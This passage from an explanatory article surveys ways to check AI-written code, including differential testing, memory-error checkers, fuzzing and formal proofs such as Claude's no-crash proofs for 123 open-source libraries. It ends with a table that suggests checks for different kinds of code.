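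In the study by Goel and colleagues, a model wrote inputs for comparisons like these, and adding them raised the share of planted faults caught from 77.1% to 84.7%. A much larger comparison tested a new interpreter that an AI model had written in Rust to run part of the Python language. Researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs in both the new interpreter and the standard one, and the results matched in 99.95% of cases, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. The roughly 850 programs with different results were all known edge cases.

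### Memory errors in C and C++

A C++ program that reads position −1 of an array often continues without any sign of trouble. With a memory-error checker such as AddressSanitizer, the compiler adds a check to each use of memory, and the program stops with a report if it reads outside an array or uses memory it has already released. These checks slow the program, so teams normally use them only for testing.

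The checker monitors only what the program does during a run, so it can't find a fault in code that no test reaches. Teams often combine it with fuzz testing, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it crash.

Neither method helps much when a program runs normally but gives a wrong answer. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The paper tests four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best.

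### Formal proof

Tests check some inputs, while a formal proof can cover all of them. A person or a model first writes a **specification**, a precise statement of what the program must do. The proof is a chain of logical steps showing that the code meets the specification, and a small program called a proof checker verifies each step. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense while attempting a proof, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again.

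In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem showed that formal verification can work on a large scale. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The libraries already had fuzz tests, and the researchers turned the aim of each test into a specification. Claude then wrote proofs for 239 of these tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The work took a few weeks.

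Each proof shows that the test program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check for any input smaller than 64 megabytes. A fuzz test cannot prove this because it can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including one in the XML library libexpat where certain inputs caused the program to write past the end of a memory area.

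The libraries could still have other bugs, because the proofs cover only the functions that the tests call. The proofs also describe a single-threaded program on a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, so they don't cover faults caused by several threads running at once, libraries loaded while the program runs, or the hardware. They mostly don't show whether the results are right, either. A version of `averageSale` that checks for days without sales but divides by the wrong number would never crash, so it could have a valid proof of this kind and still return wrong averages.

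A proof can also cover correct results, if someone writes down what "correct" means. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved in *AlphaProof Code* that the software library behind the messaging app Signal has several of the security properties its designers intended, such as keeping past messages secret if an attacker later steals a key. Agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which the checker verified. But the result also depends on people trusting that about 26,000 lines describing the properties and the processor are right.

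Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the specification is replacing the proof as the hard part of verification. Their company, Runtime Verification, sells help with specifications, but the point is sound. If the specification for `salesByDay` used calendar dates, the program could be proven to match it and still be wrong.

Parts of a program that the proof doesn't cover can also fail. In February 2026, Symbolic Software (2026) criticised Cryspen, which develops the formally verified cryptography library libcrux, because a bug in one of the library's internal components had made it produce wrong outputs. A week later, Bhargavan (2026) wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, on Cryspen's website, that developers should state exactly what they have verified, against which specification and under which assumptions. A team that relies on a "verified"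 library should look for such a statement.

### Which checks suit which code

For most teams, formal proof is worth considering only for small, critical pieces of code with a clear specification. The table lists suggested checks for different kinds of code. "Tested" means that a study has evaluated the check on real or planted faults, but none of these studies measured whether a working team that uses the check has fewer bugs that reach release.

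| Kind of code | Checks to add | Tested or judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Typed, such as Java or Rust | Separate types for values that are easy to confuse, such as calendar days and trading days | Judgement |
| Untyped, such as much Python and JavaScript | Static analysis for undefined names on every change | Tested: Liu and colleagues found many such faults in AI-written commits |
| C and C++ | Memory-error checker during ordinary tests and fuzz tests | Judgement, based on long use with human-written code |
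| Well tested | Mutation testing of the changed lines | Tested in Python: good tests still missed 23% of planted faults |
| Poorly tested | Tests written by the agent; comparison of old and new behaviour | Tested in Python, but a person should examine failures because generated tests reject much correct code |
| Common language and libraries | Normal checks and a small random audit | Judgement |
| Niche language or private library | Documentation and examples for the agent; a larger share of the audit | Documentation and examples tested, with modest gains; audit size is judgement |
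| Low cost of failure | Light review and a quick way to undo changes | Judgement |
| High cost of failure | Property-based tests, a second human reviewer and planted bugs to measure review | Judgement |
| High cost of failure, small and clearly specified | Formal proof of the most important properties | Tested for crashes and memory errors in 123 libraries |
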